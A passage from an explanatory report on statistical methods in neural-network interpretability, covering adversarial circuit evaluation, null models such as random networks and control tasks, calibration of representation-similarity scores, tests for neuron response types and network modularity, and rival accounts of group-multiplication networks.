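Results on a small group of prompts may be very different without noticeably changing the average. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for such prompts in three published circuits: the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small; the docstring circuit, which names the next parameter in the description of a Python function; and the greater-than circuit, which completes a range of years. For each of a million pairs of prompts, they ran the circuit on one prompt, took the values for everything outside the circuit from the other prompt, and measured how far the output diverged from the full model's. The pairs in this table follow the original studies, so in IOI, for example, both prompts mention the same place and object.

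| Circuit | Average divergence | 99th percentile | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The IOI circuit fails on ordinary sentences. Given a prompt in which Stephen and Jacob had fun at the house and Jacob gave a necklace to someone, the full model predicts Stephen, while the IOI circuit predicts Jacob with high confidence. The greater-than circuit does well even in its worst cases, where its divergence is about as large as the IOI circuit's average and the answers it rates most likely are still permissible years.

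The IOI circuit sometimes fails badly, but the size of its worst failures doesn't prove that they form a separate category of prompt. The 99th percentile of the IOI cases lies 3.57 standard deviations above the average, and the worst case lies 15.47 above it. A single skewed distribution can have a tail this long. In an exponential distribution, which has no separate groups, the 99th percentile lies 3.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of a million independent values typically lies about 13 above it.

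In a harsher version of the test, which allowed replacement values from any other prompt, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found that many of the worst IOI cases involved a kiss or a necklace. They then grouped the whole sample by object and found that these two did especially badly in the extreme percentiles, although some other objects did too. They suggest that components outside the circuit may become active in romantic contexts. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but they checked the pattern on the same sample in which they noticed it, and the dataset contains only eight objects. The prompt that supplies the replacement values can also cause a failure. In seven of the ten worst docstring pairs, these values came from the same prompt.

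### Checking whether the cases are alike

The easiest check is to plot the individual cases next to their average. This usually makes it obvious if the cases form two separate clusters or if a few extreme values account for the whole result. A plot with a single hump is less conclusive, because different mechanisms can produce similar scores.

The next step is to stratify, or calculate the result separately for each group of cases that might differ. This works best if the researcher chooses the groups before seeing the results and avoids grouping by anything the claimed cause could have influenced. She can report the groups separately or combine them with the same weights on both sides of the comparison, as in the version of Simpson's paradox with equal numbers of early and late heads.

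When measurements come from several networks, a mixed-effects model can separate variation within networks from variation between them. For neuron i in network j, it might take the form

y_ij = μ + βx_ij + a_j + b_j x_ij + ε_ij

Here x_ij is 1 for one type of neuron and 0 for the other, and β is the average difference between the types. The term a_j shifts all the scores in network j, b_j is how far that network's difference departs from β, and ε_ij is the remaining noise. Fitting the model gives an estimate of β whose standard error allows for differences between networks. It also shows how much b_j varies, so the researcher can see whether β describes most networks or only their average. But the usual version assumes that a_j and b_j follow bell curves, and five networks are too few to check that assumption.

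With only five networks, it is often clearer to calculate one difference per network and treat each network as a single observation. If the types did not differ, all five differences would still have the same sign 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 6.25% of the time, so even unanimous agreement would miss the usual 5% threshold in a simple sign test. Five copies of GPT-2 with different random seeds can support a claim about GPT-2's design and training data, but that claim may not extend to other models, because Pythia-160M's prompt families suggest that even a similar model may organise the same task differently.

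### When the average is the right answer

An average is still appropriate when the claim is about the average. An engineer estimating how much accuracy she will lose by deleting certain attention heads needs the mean over the prompts her users send, whether or not those prompts share a mechanism. Moore and Kuchibhotla accept that group comparisons are necessary in studies that damage a brain region to test whether it matters for learning. Such a comparison can show that the region matters without showing what any one animal's learning curve looks like.

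Individual cases are also noisier than averages. Estes and Maddox (2005), in *Risks of drawing inferences about cognitive processes from model fits*, treat the choice between fitting models to individuals and fitting them to averages as a trade-off between two sets of risks. Dividing the data into smaller groups brings back the noise that averaging reduces. Suppose a circuit has an 80% chance of being right on every prompt, and a researcher splits 1,000 prompts at random into 50 groups of 20. The accuracies of the best and worst groups will typically differ by about 40 percentage points, although all the prompts are equally difficult for the circuit. If she names the worst group as a category after seeing these results, the category will reflect only noise.

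Rai and colleagues guarded against this when they tried to find groups automatically. They clustered prompts by which edges mattered for each one, searched for a circuit in each cluster, and compared the results with random splits of the same data. In the seven pairs of variants where neither circuit had transferred to the other variant, the clusters separated the two variants. Four of these pairs also showed a clear division in which circuit worked on which prompts, and a fifth showed a weaker one. Random splits showed a division in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, the clusters were not consistently more structured than the random splits.

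## Null models and what each one rules out

The random splits that Rai and colleagues used for comparison are a null model, a version of the data without the structure they were looking for. The dead salmon in a 2009 brain-imaging study served the same purpose. Its brain could not respond to the emotions in a photograph, so any response the analysis found had to come from the analysis.

Interpretability researchers can use random networks, shuffled labels or random circuits as null models. Each removes something different, so a finding can hold up against one but not another.

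### From many tests to random networks

The salmon study ran many tests without correcting for their number. If a scan covers 10,000 places and the analyst accepts any place with a p-value below 0.001, about ten will pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests to keep the overall error rate at 5%. This lowers the threshold to 0.000005, and usually no place passes by chance.

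*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a position paper at the 2026 ICML conference, deliberately runs many significance tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. It runs 300 film-review sentences through a BERT model with random weights and tests whether the principal components of each layer correlate with the sentences' sentiment. Some correlations have p-values below 0.05, but a correction would probably eliminate them. It would not eliminate the result of the probe that predicted sentiment from the same random network, because that probe does perform better than guessing, and the mistake there is using guessing as the baseline.

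The paper's remedy is to run the whole analysis on B randomised networks as well and calculate

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the observed score) / (B + 1)

For example, suppose a probe on a trained network is 78% accurate. The researcher randomises the weights 20 times, trains a new probe each time, and finds that two probes reach 78%. Then p = 3/21, or about 0.14, which is weak evidence that training made a difference. If none had reached 78%, p would have been 1/21, or about 0.048.

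The added 1 counts the trained network itself. If training made no difference, the trained network's score would be equally likely to take any of the 21 places in the ranking, so it would come first one time in 21. The test is valid for any B, but p cannot fall below 1/(B + 1). With 100 random networks the minimum is about 0.0099, which is too high for a Bonferroni correction over BERT's 12 layers. That correction requires p to be at most 0.0042, which takes at least 239 random networks. Comparing the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each random network requires fewer random networks, and it gives the trained and random networks the same advantage from choosing the best layer.

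### Three probes against 100 random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three probe experiments, each with 100 randomised networks.

In the first experiment, linear probes predicted the sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences from BERT's activations, averaged over each sentence. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did statistically distinguishably better than probes on the random networks. Probes can do well on a random network because the average still reflects which words the sentence contains. BERT's measured advantage grew in later layers, and a larger experiment might detect it, since each probe had only 900 training sentences for 768 weights.

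The task in the second experiment was to identify the part of speech of each word in 500 sentences. Of BERT's layers, only the middle ones beat the random networks, and by a much smaller margin than they beat a baseline that always guesses the most common label.

The third experiment tested whether Pythia-160M represents where places are. Probes predicted latitude and longitude from the activations for place names, and were scored by R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the predictions explain. The random networks kept Pythia's trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input, but had random weights in every later layer.

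The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the final layers the difference was about 25 standard deviations of the random networks' scores. This difference could still be small in R² if the random networks vary little. If their scores had a standard deviation of 0.002, for example, 25 standard deviations would be 0.05.

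The paper concludes that the model learns to represent space beyond what the embeddings contain. To show that the trained layers add spatial information in linear form, the final layers have to beat both the random layers and the embeddings' R² of 0.45. A final layer with an R² of 0.42 would beat the random layers but not the embeddings, so it would show only that the trained layers preserve the coordinates better than random layers do.

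### What a match with a random network means

The first experiment does not rule out that BERT's activations contain information about sentiment. Random networks preserve real structure in their input. If a trained network only matches them, training was not needed to produce the pattern, but the pattern may still be there.

For parts of speech, the paper points out that much of the information is already in the token embeddings and survives random layers, so the useful quantity is how much the trained network adds. If guessing is 50% accurate, random networks 70% and the trained network 80%, training accounts for only 10 of the 30 points above guessing. If random networks already reach 95%, training can add at most 5 points. The paper suggests also testing a property that a linear probe cannot read from the tokens.

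The same objection applies to the autoencoders trained on random transformers, since their latents may correctly describe structure that comes from the text. It does not apply to the right angles and simplices that also appear for nonsense word categories, because that null model removes the meaning of the categories and leaves no real structure in the input to explain the match.

### Shuffled labels and control tasks

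Instead of changing the network, a researcher can change the labels. The simplest way is to shuffle them. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) applies this to geographic probes, shuffling the targets ten times and reporting how much smaller the error is with the real ones:

1 − (error with real targets / average error with shuffled targets)

If a probe misses by 1,500 km on average with the real coordinates and by 2,000 km with shuffled ones, the reduction is 25%.

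Shuffled labels are easy to beat because even a very powerful probe can't learn anything from them that carries over to new examples. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a harder comparison for part-of-speech probes. Its control task assigns each word in the vocabulary a random tag and uses that tag wherever the word occurs, so "run" might always count as an adverb. A probe that memorises a tag for each word can then succeed on new sentences, as long as it saw the words in training.

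They called the difference between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control task selectivity. These are their results for the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, with 45 possible tags:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

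The three probes are almost equally accurate on real parts of speech. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units also learns nearly all the random tags, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about how ELMo represents grammar.

Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 vs. 31.4 points). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may make it easier to identify the word, which helps with both the real task and the control task.

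The random tag in a control task depends on the word, and the activations contain information about the word, so they contribute to the probe's score. The score therefore doesn't measure only the probe's power to memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that gets its answers by prompting the model and scores 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it would be the least selective probe in the comparison, but other results in the paper suggest it is the most selective. This means the measure works best for comparing similar probes on the same activations.

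A control task should also test for the shortcut a probe is likely to use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising an activation's position. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. All 50 probes at the layers the paper focuses on beat the second control, so they do more than recognise positions.

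### Matching the null to the claim

| Null model | What it removes | What a result above it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The link between activations and labels | The activations carry some information about the labels |
| Control task | The meaning of the labels, but not their link to words | The probe does more than memorise a label for each word |
| Random weights | Everything the network learned | Training strengthened the pattern |
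| Random weights with trained embeddings | Everything the later layers learned | Training of the later layers strengthened the pattern |
| Random rotation of the activations | The special status of individual neurons | The pattern depends on particular neurons |
| Random circuits of the same size | The choice of edges | These edges matter more than an equal number of others |

A rotation preserves all distances and angles between activations. A linear probe can learn the rotated direction, so rotation is useless as a null model for most probe results. It is useful for testing claims about neurons, as in Gurnee and colleagues' search for universal neurons. The comparison between BERT's neurons and random directions worked similarly.

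*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests randomising a single block of layers to test whether that block matters, and using partly trained networks, which can show when a pattern develops.

### Circuits against random circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, designed statistical tests for circuits. Three of them describe an ideal circuit:

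- *Equivalence*: the circuit should outscore the full model on about half of the prompts. They allowed anything from 40% to 60%.
- *Independence*: once the circuit is gone, the scores of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's scores.
- *Minimality*: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers added to it.

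They applied these tests to six circuits. Two were in transformers compiled from known programs and served as positive controls, and the other four were circuits that researchers had found in trained transformers. This report has already described three of those four. The fourth, the induction circuit, continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
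|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

A circuit can fail the equivalence test over a small difference, because the test counts how often the circuit outscores the model and ignores the margin. A circuit that scored 1% below the model on every prompt would fail completely. The equivalence and independence tests also assume that the circuit is ideal until the data show otherwise, so a poor circuit can pass if there are too few prompts. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often this happens. The failures of minimality are more informative, because Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's edges, and about a fifth of the IOI circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness.

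A more lenient test checks whether a circuit is more faithful than random ones. The researchers built 100 random circuits of a given size by joining random paths from the model's input to its output. They required 95% confidence that the real circuit beats at least 90% of such circuits, which meant beating at least 96 of the 100. The IOI and greater-than circuits passed even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's edges, and the docstring and induction circuits passed against random circuits containing 30%.

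This does not make the IOI circuit three times as good. A random circuit should match the real one if it contains all of the real circuit's edges, which is much less likely when the real circuit is large. If each edge had a 90% chance of inclusion, a random circuit would contain all the edges of a 5-edge circuit 59% of the time, but all of a 50-edge circuit's only 0.5% of the time.

Removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing random circuits made from the model's other edges. But for the IOI and greater-than tasks, removing the circuit also did more damage than removing the entire model. This happened only when the researchers replaced activations with values from an altered prompt. Replacing every activation amounts to running the intact model on the altered prompt, whereas replacing only some of them mixes two prompts and can push the output further off. Damage alone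 is therefore a poor measure of a circuit's quality.

### Signals that disappear under stricter nulls

Kendiukhov (2026), in *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?*, used a series of null models to study two networks trained on gene activity, scGPT and Geneformer. An automated system built on an OpenAI model proposed and tested 141 hypotheses about their geometry, many of them about whether it reveals which genes regulate which others. The nulls included

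- shuffling the values of each feature across genes
- shuffling the labels that say which pairs of genes have a regulatory link
- rewiring the graph that connects each gene to its nearest neighbours, while keeping each gene's number of connections
- shuffling the labels only among pairs of genes that are similarly active in the same cells

The strictest audit required a result to beat the 95th percentile of every null family. About 27 hypotheses passed the main null chosen for them, but fewer than 15 passed this audit.

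One measure of distance between genes improved the prediction of regulatory links by 0.017 on the area under the ROC curve. The improvement fell to 0.008 against a stricter null that matched gene pairs for shared activity, and it was no longer significant in two of three tissue datasets. Genes that are active in the same cells tend to lie close together in the network, whether or not one regulates the other. Ordinary label shuffling removes this tendency along with any regulatory signal, so an improvement over shuffled labels could come from either.

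Hypotheses with large effects could still fail stricter controls. At least 15 improved the prediction by more than 0.03 and then failed. One improved it by 0.112, among the largest effects in the study, but passed in only one of six combinations of tissue and data split. When the system added more biological annotations to its most robust result, the improvement grew from 0.094 to 0.134, but the number of tissue splits that passed fell to zero.

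Failing a strict null does not always count against a claim, because the null may itself contain the pattern. Kendiukhov looked for loops in the arrangement of genes in scGPT and found more of them than in shuffled data in nearly every layer. None of 24 tests against rewired graphs was significant. Kendiukhov concludes that the loops depend on exactly which genes are neighbours. But rewiring changes the neighbours, so if the rewired graphs have as many loops, the particular neighbours are not needed to explain the number of loops. Rewiring also tends to break up tight groups of neighbours and create new loops, so the rewired graph is a doubtful example of a network without loops.

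The totals are only a rough guide to how often such claims hold. At a 5% error rate, 141 tests of false hypotheses would produce about seven positive results, although requiring agreement across tissues would lower that number. The system also chose new hypotheses after seeing earlier results on the same data, and the study is a preprint by a single author.

An effect can also disappear when an unfair comparison is corrected. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (Dhiman, 2026) compared a network wired like part of a fruit fly's brain with randomly wired ones. After five training steps, the fly network had an error of 0.514, compared with 0.698 for a random network. But both had started from weights already trained on the fly's wiring. When both started from random weights, the difference in error vanished and the difference in average activity shrank by 97%.

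Dhiman then used a null that preserved each neuron's number of incoming and outgoing connections, and the remaining difference in activity disappeared. But the procedure made only 250,000 swaps of two connections each in a network with about 1.5 million connections, so at least two thirds of the fly's wiring stayed in place. If the wiring did help, this null could have kept most of the benefit, which weakens the evidence from this comparison. The networks also trained for at most ten steps, too few to tell how they would compare after full training.

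### Why wide networks look alike

Null models are also necessary for comparing two networks. The *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even if one network processes images and another processes text. Much of the evidence came from running image models on pictures and language models on the captions, then measuring how similarly the two kinds of model arrange the same items.

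A common measure is linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA. For each network, the researcher subtracts the average activation and makes a table of dot products between the activations for every pair of inputs. CKA is the cosine between the two tables, treated as long lists of numbers. A score of 1 means the tables are identical up to scale.

Unrelated networks do not score 0. If a network has many more dimensions than there are inputs, random activations are nearly perpendicular to one another, as random word vectors were in Gemma's space. Its table then has large numbers on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere. So does the table of any other wide network, and the two match for that reason alone. For n inputs and two networks whose activations are pure noise, spread evenly over d dimensions, the expected score is about

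d / (n + d)

With 1,024 inputs, the baseline is 0.06 for 64 dimensions, 0.5 for 1,024 and 0.89 for 8,192. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so their baseline is lower, but it still rises with the number of those directions and falls as inputs are added.

Another measure, mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, is the share of each input's k nearest neighbours that the two networks have in common. For n inputs, its baseline is k/(n − 1) regardless of the networks' width, which is about 1% for ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs.

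Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score, which inflates both measures for deeper networks. Two 12-layer networks have 144 layer pairs and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the deeper networks have more chances of a high score by luck.

### Recalibrating the Platonic hypothesis

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for width and depth together. They shuffled which caption belongs to which picture, repeated the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers, and took a high percentile of the resulting scores as a threshold τ. The calibrated score is

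(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

where s is the original score, or 0 if s is below τ. A score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of image and language models. It lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. More capable language models therefore shared more nearest neighbours with the image models, but there was little evidence that the overall arrangement of items was more similar. The distances between neighbours did not match either. Gröger and colleagues call their narrower claim, that networks converge on shared neighbourhoods, the *Aristotelian representation hypothesis* and describe it as a refinement of the Platonic one.

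*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) supports part of this result. It reports that calibrated alignment weakens, and depends less on model capacity, as the test requires closer agreement on how similar the items are.

According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026; not the Shi behind the circuit tests), the calibration has its own weakness, because the best real match and the highest chance score may come from different layers. Suppose the best match between a small language model and an image model is 0.60, in a layer where chance gives 0.20, but another layer sets the threshold at 0.50. The calibrated score is 0.20. In a larger model, the best match rises to 0.65, but the other layer becomes more complex and raises the threshold to 0.58. The calibrated score falls to about 0.17, even though the real match improved and the chance level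 in its layer stayed at 0.20.

They measured how closely CKA followed model size in four families of language models:

| Family | Correlation with size, original CKA | Correlation with size, calibrated CKA |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend disappeared or reversed in the three families where the chance level grew at least as fast as the original score. The calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families when the researchers chose either the middle or the last layer in advance.

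This is a good reason to treat convergence in overall arrangement as an open question, but it does not show that convergence happens. OpenLLaMA and LLaMA-1 have only three sizes each, and three models fall into any given order by chance one time in six. Preprocessing the activations another way reversed the BLOOMZ trend in the middle layer for both neighbour overlap and CKA.

Neighbour overlap also depends on the number of inputs. As the set of images grew from 256 to 16,384, the typical overlap between the ten nearest neighbours in image and language models fell from 9.1% to 0.85%. The ten nearest items are much closer in a larger set, so overlap requires finer agreement. The overlap expected by chance fell faster, from 3.9% to 0.06%, so the measured overlap rose from about twice the chance level to about 14 times.

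Shuffling the captions rules out agreement that would appear between unrelated items, but it cannot show that training produced the agreement. Two untrained language models given the same sentences would probably share many neighbours, because both would give similar vectors to sentences with many words in common. Similarity already present in the inputs is a less likely explanation for agreement between pictures and captions, and it does not explain why agreement increases with capability. Repeating the comparison with untrained networks would test this explanation directly.

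## Testing chosen categories against rival ones

A category that beats a null model may still explain less than a rival category. Suppose a researcher sorts neurons into "noun" and "verb" neurons, and these labels explain 30% of the variance in some score, compared with 2% for shuffled labels. If sorting the same neurons into "long word" and "short word" neurons explains 60%, her result was not due to chance, but "noun" and "verb" are probably the wrong labels for it.

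To defend her labels for neurons, a researcher would need to know whether the neurons fall into groups at all, whether a rival division of equal complexity predicts new cases better, and whether the network's computation depends on the distinction.

### One peak or two

Cutting a continuum in the middle produces two groups with very different averages, so a difference between averages is not evidence of a gap. Hartigan and Hartigan's 1985 dip test checks for a gap directly, using the cumulative curve, which gives the share of scores at or below each value. If the scores have a single peak, this curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. The dip is the largest vertical distance between the observed curve and the closest curve with that shape.

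The evenly spread formality scores from the earlier example have a dip of 0, and the version with a gap between 0.35 and 0.65 has a dip of 0.15. The largest possible dip is 0.25, for two equal spikes. To get a p-value, the researcher compares the dip of her scores with the dips of random samples from an even spread. With 100 scores, fewer than one in 20 such samples have a dip above 0.05, so the gap would be easy to detect.

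The test can miss real groups. Two bell curves of equal size and width merge into a single peak if their centres are no more than two standard deviations apart. The test can also find groups that the researcher created, because it works on one score at a time and she has to choose that score. In a space with more dimensions than there are cases, some direction will almost always separate any two sets of cases perfectly. Projecting the cases onto that direction gives two sharp peaks, even if she assigned the labels at random. She therefore has to choose the direction without using the labels, or apply the test to cases she didn't use to choose it.

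### Response types among neurons

Neuroscientists face the same problem in many dimensions when they ask whether neurons come in distinct response types or in every possible mixture. Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland (2014), in *A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making*, designed new tests for neurons in the rat's parietal cortex. One test, now called PAIRS (projection angle index of response similarity), compares each neuron with those whose responses are most similar to its own.

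The researcher first uses PCA to reduce each neuron's responses to a short list of numbers, which she treats as an arrow. For each neuron, she finds the k neurons whose arrows point in the most similar directions and averages the angles to them. If neurons come in types, most will have neighbours at very small angles. She then repeats the calculation on random Gaussian data and computes

PAIRS = (θ_random − θ_data) / θ_random

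where each θ is a median angle. A score of 0 means no more clustering than in the random data. *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex* (2019) reports scores of 0.67 to 0.70 for 2,380 neurons, whichever value of k from 2 to 39 the researchers used.

A population without types can also get a high PAIRS score. Suppose neurons are scattered in a plane in one smooth Gaussian cloud that is five times as wide as it is tall. Most arrows point roughly left or right, so neighbours are closer in angle than they would be in a round cloud. For a large population, the typical angle between neighbours is about 2.6 times smaller, which gives a score of about 0.6. If the eight components in the orbitofrontal study kept their unequal variances, some of its score could come from this effect. The researchers used PAIRS as a second check on categories they had found by another method,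 so their conclusion does not depend on this score alone.

The modified test, ePAIRS, replaces the round cloud with one stretched in the same way as the data. *Thalamus-driven functional populations in frontal cortex support decision-making* (2022) applies it to mouse neurons, each described by 26 numbers that capture 98% of the variance in activity over time. *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* (2025) fits a Gaussian with the same covariance as its data, draws simulated neurons from it, and compares the angles between each neuron and its three nearest neighbours.

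Matching the covariance removes the effect of stretching, but other shapes without gaps can still produce a significant result. If neurons were spread evenly along a curve winding through three dimensions, neighbours on the curve would be much closer in angle than neighbours in a cloud that fills the space. ePAIRS would reject its null even though the neurons form a continuum. A significant result therefore rules out a single Gaussian cloud, but the researcher still has to show that there are gaps.

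The answer also depends on which neurons are tested. Posani, Wang and colleagues analysed more than 14,000 recorded units from 43 regions of the mouse cortex in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, published in Nature in 2026 (Zuckerman Institute, 2026). According to The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*, they found no clear groups within a region, except in the primary sensory areas, but clusters emerged when they compared neurons across regions. Pooling neurons from every layer of an artificial network could likewise produce clusters that simply correspond to the layers. However, neurons within a single area can also cluster. *Sequence Learning Induces Selectivity to Multiple Task Parameters in Mouse Somatosensory Cortex* (2021) describes neurons from one area in trained mice that clustered more than any of 10,000 random datasets.

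### Clusters in a network's wiring

In an artificial network, researchers can look for groups in the connections as well as in the responses. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated each neuron as a point and the absolute size of each weight as the strength of a connection. They then used a standard algorithm to divide the neurons into clusters with strong connections inside and weak ones between them. Their score for a division into clusters X₁ to X_k is

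n-cut = Σ (weight of connections leaving X_i) / (total weight of connections at neurons in X_i)

Connections inside a cluster count twice in the denominator, once for each end. Dividing n-cut by k gives the average share of a cluster's connection weight that leads out of it. A lower share means a more modular network.

Comparing a trained network with freshly initialised ones shows whether training affected the clusters. Comparing it with a copy whose weights have been shuffled within each layer shows whether the clusters depend on how the weights are arranged or only on there being a few large weights and many small ones. The next table covers small networks that Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, divided into ten clusters after pruning, which removed 90% of the connections. The networks classified handwritten digits (MNIST) or pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST),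 and some were trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training.

| Task | Dropout | Weight leaving a cluster | The same, shuffled weights | Networks that beat all 320 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | no | 71% | 74% | 10 of 10 |
| Digits | yes | 67% | 74% | 10 of 10 |
| Clothing | no | 70% | 73% | 9 of 10 |
| Clothing | yes | 65% | 73% | 10 of 10 |

Ten equal clusters chosen at random would have about 90% of their weight leaving them. The clustering algorithm reduces this to 73 or 74% in shuffled networks, so most of the apparent modularity comes from the algorithm's search. In trained networks the figure is 3 to 8 points lower. This difference is consistent across networks but small, and two thirds of the weight still crosses between clusters.

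The result does not hold for every setting. With two clusters instead of ten, none of the 40 networks was significantly more modular than its shuffles. Filan and colleagues also compared six large image classifiers trained on ImageNet with 100 shuffles each, and all six passed. But in an earlier study, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), five of ten networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, were less modular than all of their shuffles.

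Filan also tested where the clusters come from by training networks on images of random noise with random labels. Networks given 60,000 images failed to learn the labels and ended up no more modular than their shuffled versions, so training steps alone do not produce the extra modularity. With only 3,000 images, all ten networks trained without dropout memorised the labels, and all ten were more modular than their shuffled versions. Clusters therefore accompany learning even when a network only memorises random labels, which makes them poor evidence that it has divided its task into sensible parts.

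A more specific prediction failed. If separate clusters handled separate kinds of input, networks trained on a mixture of digits and pictures of vertical lines should be more modular than networks trained on either alone. The networks trained on the mixture had an n-cut of about 8.0, between 7.4 for lines and 8.9 for digits.

In networks of this type, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 can also change the n-cut, even though every output stays the same. When Filan and colleagues trained networks to be more modular, they standardised the weights to prevent this. To connect clusters with function, Filan's thesis compares the effect of disabling a cluster with that of disabling random neurons. Some clusters, but not all, mattered more than random groups.

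### Two accounts of group multiplication

A division that has passed a test for groups still has to be compared with other divisions of equal complexity, because adding categories always improves the fit to the data at hand. It is best to estimate each category's average from some of the cases and use it to predict the rest, since a division that only fits noise will predict the remaining cases poorly.

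Networks trained on group multiplication are a good example because two teams described them in different terms. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five cards. The network receives two rearrangements, a and b, and must output the single rearrangement ab that has the same effect as doing b and then a.

Chughtai and colleagues, whose 2023 study of universality used this task, explained the networks through representations. In group theory, a representation assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each operation so that multiplying matrices matches combining operations: ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). On this account the network encodes the two matrices, multiplies them, and gives each possible answer c the score

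tr(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹)) = tr(ρ(abc⁻¹))

where c⁻¹ undoes c and tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. The sum is largest when abc⁻¹ changes nothing, which is when c = ab. Part of their evidence was that a few representations accounted for most of the variation in the weights and activations.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) examined the same kind of network in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and described a different algorithm. Of the 120 rearrangements, 24 leave the first card where it is, and these form a smaller group. Following each of the 24 with the same rearrangement gives a set of 24 called a coset. All 120 rearrangements divide into five cosets, one for each position where the first card can end up.

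A network can multiply with cosets by combining many small tests, such as whether ab moves the first card to third place. It does if b moves the first card to some place and a moves the card in that place to third. A neuron can receive one number from b that depends only on where b sends the first card, and another from a that depends only on the place from which a moves a card to third. If the weights make the two numbers cancel exactly when those places match, the neuron is inactive for a match. A partner neuron with opposite signs is active for the mismatches that the first one misses. Activity in either neuron then counts against every answer that puts the first card third. Enough tests of this kind rule out all but one answer.

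Chughtai and colleagues' evidence could not rule this out. The simplest representation that tells all 120 rearrangements apart uses 4 × 4 matrices, and the functions that can be built from their entries have 16 free numbers. Any function that depends only on where the first card goes is one of these, once its average is subtracted. The share of a neuron that the representation explains will therefore be 100% whether the neuron uses cosets or uses the matrices in some other way.

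Under the stricter coset account, the number a neuron receives from b takes only five values. For any function built from the 4 × 4 matrices, the destination of a single card explains 25% of the variance, averaged over the five cards. Dividing the 120 rearrangements into five equal sets at random would explain about 3%. Grouping a neuron's inputs by coset would therefore explain roughly seven times as much variance as a random grouping, even if the neuron did not follow the coset account. To support cosets over representations, a researcher has to find figures close to 100% and allow for having searched for the card that fits best.

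In networks trained on rearrangements of five and of six items, Stander and colleagues found neurons that respond according to cosets. This is evidence for the coset account over the general version of the matrix account. Chughtai and colleagues' description is still true in one respect, because the activations do lie in the spaces that the representations define, but it is less precise than it could be.

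Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) combined the coset and matrix accounts in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*. The five places can be treated as the corners of a simplex in four dimensions, and each 4 × 4 matrix is a rotation or reflection that moves corners onto corners. The cosets record which corner a card goes to, while the matrices describe the movement. Both descriptions are correct, and an account that combines them can predict more than either alone.

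They also found a demanding way to compare explanations. Checking a network on every pair of five-card rearrangements takes 120 × 120 = 14,400 runs. An accurate explanation should let them prove a minimum accuracy with less work. With the earlier explanations alone, they could not prove any useful minimum. Using their combined explanation, they proved at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained, in about a third of the time needed to check every pair. For the other 55%, either the explanation is incomplete or the proof is too cautious, and the method does not distinguish between the two.

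### The clock and the pizza

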